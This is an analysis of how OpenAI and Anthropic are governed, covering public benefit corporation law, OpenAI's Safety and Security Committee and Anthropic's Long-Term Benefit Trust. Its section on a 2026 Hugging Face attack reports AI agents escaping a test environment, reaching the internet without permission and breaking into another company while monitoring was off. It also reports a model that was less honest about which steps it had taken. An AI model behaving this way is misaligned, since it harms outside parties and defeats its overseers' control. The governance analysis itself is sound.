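Critics think that giving directors a mission mostly frees them from accountability. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a law paper on OpenAI and Anthropic, is named after the ice cream maker whose independent board clashed with Unilever, its owner at the time. According to Fortune (2026), the paper argues that OpenAI's directors hurt both investors and the mission when they tried to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. Altman returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety left, followed by leading researchers. The paper argues that the people who guard the companies' missions today are no more constrained than those directors were.

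The 2023 episode is weak evidence about section 365, because OpenAI's business wasn't a PBC then and no court was involved. The directors lost to employees and investors, and a legal safe harbour does not protect directors from a staff revolt. But the critics are right about the legal position, since section 365 has so far not forced any board to do anything and protected the directors in its main test.

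In *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't*, Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, described a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company with permission to consider public goods. The statute uses the stronger word "shall", but almost nobody can enforce that requirement, so it works much like a permission.

For an ordinary model release, a PBC board's permission to weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders adds fairly little, because the business judgment rule already protects a board that delays a model after careful thought. The permission adds more when someone wants to buy the company, or when directors want to record honestly that a delay will cost money. It also means that a PBC board that rushes out a dangerous model can't say its duty to shareholders left it no choice.

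The safe harbour probably helps cautious boards more often than reckless ones, because investors with enough stock to sue are more likely to complain about a lost year of sales than about the company making money too quickly. This is the best argument for the public benefit corporation as a safety measure. But the rare investor who wants to enforce the public purpose, such as a foundation that bought stock for that reason, faces the same obstacles as a hedge fund angry about a delay.

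A company could use its charter to give that foundation a real chance. Section 365(c) allows a charter to provide that directors who fail to balance the required interests have acted in bad faith, even if they had no conflict. Directors would then risk their own money, so the company might struggle to recruit them.

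## OpenAI: a nonprofit committee with power over releases

At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop a release that the company's managers and directors want. Shareholders don't choose the committee's members and can't vote them off. But most of the members are also directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, so the committee's independence depends a good deal on who they are and when they joined.

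### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI later added a for-profit business. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and investors in the business had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

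Three of the four directors who voted for the dismissal left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, is still a director. The new board hired a law firm, which concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the dismissal probably wasn't a safety decision.

### The terms of October 2025

In 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed it. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 the two states agreed not to object in return for commitments. The business became OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

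The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, through a special class of stock. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain points out that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can too. The other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned about 26% of the stock after the restructuring, so removing directors without its support would have taken the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining stock, if each share has one vote. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

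The charter clause requiring OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions also covers the committee's members. Critics doubt that the mission sets a meaningful standard. OpenAI's tax filings once described a goal of AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the current mission leaves out the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues in Fortune (2026) that without an explicit reference to safety "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." This seems overstated, since the clause applies only to safety and security issues, and a technology that kills people would not benefit them. The Delaware Department of Justice also described the mission as including the technology's safe development, though an explicit reference to safety would still help a plaintiff.

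The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must remain a committee of the Foundation. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but can attend all board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get.

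OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers. Outsiders know that the committee can stop a release, but not whether management has to ask it before restarting a dangerous test. The only published phrase from the resolution covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee can also look at testing.

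A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this definition, and the agreement has none of the numerical limits that stock exchanges use. Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on the duties they owe to each, provided by OpenAI Group's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

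The states also required that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. If the two boards had the same members, the Foundation's directors could remove only themselves from OpenAI Group's board.

### The committee's members and its record

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI (2024), its members were D'Angelo, Altman, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would join.

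A chief executive has a conflict of interest when reviewing their own company's releases. Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Taylor also left, and Kolter became chair.

The best evidence of what the committee has done since then is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, reports that he described many other occasions when the committee's requests for information delayed a model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback.

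Sworn testimony about specific acts is much better evidence than a press release. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management's lack of pushback may mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays management could easily accept. A harder test would be the committee refusing a launch the company badly wanted, and there is no public example of that.

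It is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, the company confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken in a task, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Jain works for the company, and neither report describes any role for the committee, so management may have made a cautious decision by itself.

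The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them supervise OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and by September still had no chief executive. OpenAI Group must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, but the details of this arrangement are private.

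At the same trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so critics may be making too much of the remark. The committee's lack of staff is a more serious problem, because without staff it sees mostly what the company's employees decide to show it.

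### A second outsider and a missing report

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. He is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

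The OpenAI Foundation states that Christiano, in his role as a government adviser, will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal doesn't limit his work on the committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thought that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These opinions wouldn't count for or against his independence in Delaware courts, but they are probably what makes him most useful to a committee whose main job is to doubt management's assurances.

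Christiano was appointed several weeks before the late-October deadline. The California agreement refers to a "current" nonprofit director. That could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not, but it could just as easily mean anyone serving at the deadline. Delaware's version requires only two Foundation directors who are not on the for-profit company's board, and the Foundation now has them.

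Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the deal's first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is a fair description of the boards, though the states did not ask for more separate directors when they could have.

OpenAI Group also promised to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, but the more natural reading is that the report is late.

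### The Hugging Face attack

Most of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June date comes from Not For Private Gain.

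| 2026 | What happened | Who knew, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | Staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber test and advised that it need not stop | The staff who responded |
| July 4–8 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests | The security team, whose leaders didn't know about the message board |
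| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | Hugging Face, which didn't yet know whose agents they were |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November against both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, alleges that by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's published account instead credits its own alert, but that alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, so OpenAI's staff may not have made the connection without the announcement. The disagreement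 matters less for a suit against directors, because neither account indicates that any director knew before the attack was over.

OpenAI concedes that it already had monitoring that could have caught the agents. It ran this monitoring on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Among the oversight cases, this looks more like SolarWinds, where a monitoring system existed but worked badly, than Blue Bell, where the board had none. A shareholder would need evidence that directors knew the tests ran unmonitored and chose not to change that.

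### What the committee did before and after

Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If staff told its members in May or June, they had a red flag, and a plaintiff would want to know how they responded. If not, the committee lacked the information it most needed, which is embarrassing but much safer for the members legally. The public can't check the committee's minutes to find out, and a shareholder of OpenAI Group probably can't either.

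The record is a little better for the weeks after the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. A spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the committee was overseeing the review. A few days later OpenAI said that after the review it would discuss the incident with the committee and with the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on risk under the company's safety framework.

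OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. In its summary, OpenAI described what its researchers, security staff and monitoring had missed, but did not mention the committee. So the public doesn't know what questions the committee asked, whether it disagreed with the findings or whether it required any of the changes that followed.

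Some of those changes disrupted OpenAI's work. It paused part of its training in August, and it later said that a September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If the committee ordered either pause, that would be the best example yet of its power, and OpenAI would have good reason to say so. OpenAI hasn't, which suggests that management made the decisions, perhaps with the committee's agreement.

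### The critics' case and OpenAI's

OpenAI and its critics partly agree about the incident. OpenAI wrote that it "should never have occurred" and that, with hindsight, some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response. Not For Private Gain concluded in September that the attack was probably foreseeable and avoidable. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry that month, called the company's handling "reckless" and objected that it had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

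They disagree about what the attack shows about the company's governance. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of three of its 2025 commitments: to consider only the mission on safety, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. The first charge is the most serious but has the weakest support, since it rests mainly on the incidents themselves. The charge about resources is stronger, because OpenAI could easily answer it by naming the committee's staff and hasn't.

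The critics' most specific complaint is that OpenAI had not kept its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, up to date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year but had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework therefore doesn't reflect the committee's place in the nonprofit or its agreed power to halt releases. OpenAI had also promised to update it before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but rated the Astra model critical for cyber skills without doing so.

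In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Breaking it can lead to fines. The older framework makes more demanding promises, including some about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and departing from those is probably not a violation. An experienced safety committee would presumably notice the difference, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee reviewed either document.

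OpenAI responds that it has been unusually open. After California sued, a spokesperson said the company had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The spokesperson also said the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem every major lab has found. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside groups would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has been open, but mostly about its models, and it has disclosed almost nothing about its directors' part in the events.

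### Was the committee reviewing itself?

The committee had cleared earlier releases, presumably including GPT-5.6 Sol, before it oversaw the inquiry. Under Delaware law, approving a release doesn't by itself make a director unfit to judge a complaint about it. The earlier approvals hardly matter here because the inquiry was about containment and monitoring during tests, not whether a released model was safe.

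The inquiry did involve the committee's other job, overseeing the company's safety practices during development. A complete inquiry would have covered whether the committee knew that some dangerous tests ran without monitoring, and if not, why it hadn't asked. Even if the people overseeing the inquiry all acted honestly, they had a reason to leave those questions out, and an auditor in that position would have to step aside.

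Delaware's test for disinterestedness would probably not disqualify the committee's members. None is known to have a financial stake in the inquiry's findings, and they would face a serious risk of liability only if there were evidence that they knew of the warnings and ignored them. Not For Private Gain also warns that a warrant may tempt the committee to favour speed, because it gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI Group's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. But the shares would go to the Foundation, not to the members personally, and the mission-only clause forbids the members to consider them.

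The table lists all eleven Foundation directors and the business ties that critics have identified. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any departures from the committee since 2024, so its current members are probably D'Angelo, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter and Christiano.

| Director | Joined the board | Also on OpenAI Group's board? | Committee member | Business ties critics cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
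| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Yes | Since May 2024 | Runs Quora, a major customer; owns stock in Cerebras, a chip supplier |
| Bret Taylor, chair | November 2023 | Yes | May to September 2024 | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | Yes | May to September 2024 | Chief executive; owns stakes in several suppliers and partners |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Yes | No | None |
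| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Yes | Since May 2024 | None |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | Since June 2024 | None |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | No | Since August 2024 | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Yes | No | Firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | No | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
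| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No | Since September 2026 | None |

All the members who served during the inquiry had joined the committee by August 2024. Christiano, the only member to join since then, did so two weeks after OpenAI published the results. Three of the five members also owe duties to OpenAI Group, whose conduct they were examining.

D'Angelo is the only current member with a business tie on the critics' list. His tie through Quora is weak, as it would be for most OpenAI customers. His stake in Cerebras deserves more attention. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and Altman and D'Angelo both own stock in the company. A long pause in OpenAI's work could hurt a supplier of computing power, so a court reviewing a vote against a pause would want to know how much of D'Angelo's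 wealth is in Cerebras and whether OpenAI must pay Cerebras even during a pause. The stake would matter little in an inquiry into an escape that had already happened.

Shareholders cannot make a demand on the committee, because the claims they can bring belong to OpenAI Group. A shareholder who sued over the cost of the attack would have to disqualify five of OpenAI Group's nine directors. Altman would count as one if the complaint had evidence that he knew of the warnings and did nothing, which nobody has shown. The shareholder could then argue that Taylor and D'Angelo depend on Altman's goodwill because their companies rely on OpenAI's models, which might bring the total to three. To reach five, the shareholder would have to persuade a judge that the heads of two large banks also depend on Altman's goodwill, though their banks could buy similar models from Anthropic or Google.

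If the suit got past that stage, OpenAI Group's board could appoint a special litigation committee. Vélez and Vince would be the natural choices, since OpenAI announced their appointments the same day it disclosed its part in the attack. They would have to prove their independence, and their banks' contracts with OpenAI would count against them. Kolter and Christiano are less closely tied to the company and know more about AI safety, but a board can put only its own directors on such a committee. If OpenAI Group made either of them a director, it would break the 2025 terms.

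## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Most members of the OpenAI committee that can stop a release are also company directors. By contrast, the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) don't sit on the company's board. They can't order the company to hold back a model, but they choose most of the directors, who could do so.

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to give its directors a reason to weigh the public purpose properly when a decision's consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic", according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

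### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its share offering, describes the five classes of stock the company now has. The "general vote" in the table covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside the trust's seats.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
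|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

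Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each has one vote, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four founders can outvote all the public shareholders together. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do that alone. The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which give each another 1.6% of the general vote, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61% of the general vote.

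New stock doesn't dilute the founders' Class F share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. If a business partner sold its Class N shares to the public, those shares would generally convert to voting Class A shares. The other Class A holders would lose some influence, but the Class F share would keep its 50.1% of voting rights.

### Who fills the seven seats

An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News explains how Anthropic fills its board after the offering.

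| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, for both appointment and removal |
| Three | Class A and Class F shareholders, so in practice the founders | Nobody |

The trust therefore has four seats but complete control of only three, which is a recent change. Under the charter in force in early October, the trust had the power to elect all four directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). It had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and left the fourth seat vacant. The other directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected.

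The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Corporate law scholar Jesse Fried considers the trust's authority "watered down" because a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four choices, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

The old charter also gave the chief executive the deciding vote when the board was tied. If Anthropic kept that rule, the nominating committee could help Dario Amodei by rejecting the trust's candidates. The seventh seat would stay empty, the other six directors could split three to three, and his vote would settle it. Rejecting a candidate only to protect him would breach the duty of loyalty that committee members have as directors, but they could nearly always find something wrong with a candidate.

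### A controlled company and its committees

Nasdaq treats a listed company as "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing its directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent nominating and pay committees, but its audit committee must still be independent.

Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the trust's candidate. Nasdaq's rules did not require Anthropic to use the exemption, and it could have left the decision about the seventh seat to outside directors.

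The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust put on the board. The committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Its role is weaker than that of OpenAI's committee. Neither member is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan runs a drug company, Novartis, and so has experience waiting for a regulator's approval before selling a product.

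The committee could still matter a great deal in court. If its minutes show regular discussion of test results, Anthropic's directors will resemble Boeing's board, which won in 2024 because it had been attentive.

### The trustees and their money

Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. The other trustees appear to be:

- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court
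- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science

Stubbs joined on October 21, five days before the company publicly filed its registration statement, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Fontaine joined. A trustee who annoys the founders therefore needs only the other trustees' support to stay. The consultation's influence is harder to judge, because any objections Anthropic makes in private leave no public record.

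Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Class T share pays them nothing, and they can't sell it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the arrangements would "insulate" trustees from financial interest in the company, but by 2026 its filing described them as designed to "minimize" the trustees' exposure. The newer wording is weaker, though it may only reflect a securities lawyer's caution. Unlike stock, a fixed fee gives a trustee nothing to gain from a launch, but the trustee may not want to lose it, so it matters who sets the fee.

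Some evidence suggests that the trustees take conflicts seriously. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

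The trust also lost technical knowledge when Christiano left. None of the five current trustees made a career in technical AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters less than it would at OpenAI, because the trustees mainly judge directors rather than models. But trustees deciding whether to replace a director over a dangerous release would have to rely on someone else's account of the danger, and most people who could give one work for Anthropic.

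### What the trustees could do about a release

If the trustees think the safeguards on a model Anthropic is about to release are too weak, they can tell the board and the chief executive, since advising the company on risks is part of their job. But they have no vote on most releases. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that follow from it can go ahead.

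There is one exception. Sharma explains that if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because other developers' models already pose similar risks, so that its own adds relatively little, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's Risk Report. The trustees could then block the release under the policy by refusing. Competitive pressure makes this argument tempting, so the exception may matter more than its narrow wording suggests. But Anthropic can amend the policy more easily than its charter, and the exception applies only if somebody at the company decides that a report relies "heavily" on the argument.

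If the model doesn't fall under the exception, the trustees' remaining power is to change the board. They could remove the three directors they fully control and elect three who oppose the release. Stopping the release or dismissing the chief executive would take four of the board's seven votes, so the new directors would need one more, from the director in the seventh seat or from one of those the shareholders elected. The trust can't do either itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust couldn't remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the new prospectus.

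Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with management "will have to go through the effort of removing directors", and may not be able to remove a majority. He is right, but the threat of removal may be enough. A director whom the trustees can replace has a reason to listen when they object, and so does a chief executive who wants to avoid an open fight with them.

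Speed would be a problem in either case, because the trustees would have to learn of the danger, agree on it and find three qualified people, perhaps within weeks. In early October the trust still had an empty seat, even though a very large share offering was on the way.

### Who can change or overrule the trust

The trust's designers let a supermajority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority was to grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

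For three years, outsiders couldn't check how strong the failsafe was, because the trust agreement was private. The charter showed no weakness, since under the version in force in early October, as loops points out, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Stein-Perlman suspected that the weakness was in the private agreement and that shareholders might be able to override the trust fairly easily. In June 2026, Fortune described a legal paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted a key difference, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

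Anthropic finally published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its October filing. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E stock gives employees a vote on limited matters, probably including overruling the trust. The founders have more than half of the general vote, so outside investors could not reach a supermajority without them.

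So the listing seems to have shifted the power to overrule the trust from investors towards founders and staff. Anyone who fears that investors will push for reckless launches should probably welcome the change. It is less reassuring if the trustees disagree with the founders. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and many of them owned stock that the crisis had put at risk. Anthropic's employees may be different, since many joined because of its concern for safety. Still, they work for the founders, own Anthropic stock, and would be choosing between colleagues they know and five trustees most of them have never met.

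Once enough founders have left, the Class F share ends, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Only one group will come up for election each year, which makes a takeover slower. According to the filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public purpose even if the Class T share ended up with someone who doesn't share the mission.

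### Are the directors independent?

Directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever elected them. If a trustee told Liddell to vote against a release, he would still have to make up his own mind. Delaware courts don't treat a director as dependent on the people who elected him, and the trustees have no private stake in a release.

Directors' own holdings are unlikely to disqualify them. Hastings has 9,410 shares from stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, a small sum for a billionaire. He also set up a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends how to use the money, and the fund expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. Liddell was considering buying $3 million. These are ordinary shares that gain or lose value with everyone else's, and the law on public benefit corporations doesn't treat owning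 them as a conflict in a balancing decision.

The directors' independence from the founders is more open to challenge, but probably not enough for most plaintiffs to succeed. Suppose Dario Amodei hid a bad test result from the board, and a shareholder sued because the release later cost the company $5 billion. Amodei couldn't impartially judge a demand that the company sue him, and his sister almost certainly couldn't either. Razavi might owe a large investment profit to the founders, but that kind of profit didn't compromise a director's independence in the Trade Desk case. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan would probably have the heightened presumption of independence.

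That leaves the shareholder with two of the seven directors, but four are needed. If the seventh seat were empty, the shareholder would need only three of six. A vacancy would therefore weaken the chief executive's position in court slightly, even if it strengthened his position on the board.

If the suit survived, the board could appoint a special litigation committee. Narasimhan and Liddell would be awkward choices, because a full investigation would have to examine what their own safety committee knew. Hastings and whoever held the seventh seat would be better choices.

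### Whom a shareholder could sue

The officers are the most promising defendants because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on most releases, and exculpation doesn't protect officers from the company's own claims. The Responsible Scaling Officer may not legally count as an officer, though, because that depends on the position rather than the title. A shareholder would also have to get past the demand requirement.

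Evidence about the board would be easiest to get where the policy requires the board's approval. A shareholder with a proper purpose could expect to inspect a Risk Report that the directors approved, because it is material for a board decision. The shareholder could not expect the same access to the trust's minutes, because the trust is not part of the company.

Suing the trustees would be much harder. Shareholders can normally vote as they like, and the trustees elect directors by voting a share. Delaware makes an exception for controlling shareholders. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to change how the company is governed must not harm the company or the other shareholders deliberately or through gross negligence. Since 2025, section 144 of Delaware's corporation law has ruled out damages against controllers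 for carelessness.

It is unclear whether the trust is a controller under section 144, which covers holders who can choose a majority of the board. The trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, so the nominating committee's veto may take it outside the definition, although Anthropic counts as controlled under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust. Founder LLC is more likely to be a controller, because it holds most of the general vote. No court has considered either question. A shareholder would have a plausible claim against Founder LLC if the founders voted out a director to hide a crime, but not if they merely elected directors who favour quick releases.

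The trustees have duties under the trust agreement, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglect it. The agreement therefore names who can enforce it. Sharma reports that outside investors need at least 10% of the voting power to do so, not counting the founders' Class F share or any shares the trustees own, and that they must have held it for a year and keep it until the litigation ends. According to figures in the Financial Express, each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2% of the class. If the threshold means 10% of the Class A stock, it would be about 750 million shares, worth roughly $60 billion at the offer price.

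The trustees themselves, the company and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement. Stein-Perlman once feared that investors could use their enforcement right to undermine the trust, but was told that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Trustees who defer too much to Anthropic seem at least as serious a danger, because the only people able to object would be the trustees, the company, its founders and some very large investors. None of them represents the public, and large investors are especially unlikely to complain that the trustees are too lenient about a profitable launch.

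### A real check, or the founders' last word?

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent the weekend after OpenAI dismissed Altman telling worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His reassurance also implies that the trust can't act as abruptly as OpenAI's nonprofit board did. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said stability was "key" to the design but still thought a similar crisis was possible at Anthropic.

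Defenders can reasonably argue that a check can be worth having even if it can't fire the chief executive. Anthropic chose to give three board seats, and a say in a fourth, to people who make no money from its stock. The directors in those seats get the same information as the rest of the board, vote on all its decisions and don't owe their seats to the founders. Gadinis, who is sceptical of the trust's power, also expects the listing to help, because investors will ask many questions and the company will want to answer them.

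The sceptics have the stronger argument about who would win an open fight between the trust and the founders. In a disagreement about a launch, the founders would start with three friendly seats and would be expected to control the committee that decides the seventh. If they lost the board anyway, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Fried's phrase "watered down" seems fair, because the trust used to elect a majority on its own and now needs a founder-controlled committee to agree.

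An open fight may be the wrong test, though. Most disagreements over a model are about a few more weeks of testing, and three directors may be able to get those weeks by insisting on them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is no public example yet of the trustees removing a director or refusing a Risk Report, so the first sign of how much the founders will tolerate may be how the committee responds to the trust's candidate for the seventh seat.

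## Employees who object to a safety decision

An employee who thinks the board approved a dangerous model cannot, as an employee, sue over the decision, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Employees can raise concerns inside the company, report some dangers to the authorities, and sue if the company punishes them for doing so. Those who own stock also have shareholders' rights.

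Whistleblower law protects the employee's job but doesn't reverse the safety decision. Suppose a tester warns that a new model can help people make nerve gas, and the company fires the tester and launches the model. The tester sues, wins the job back and collects two years' pay. The model stays on sale because the court only had to decide why the company fired the tester.

### What California protects

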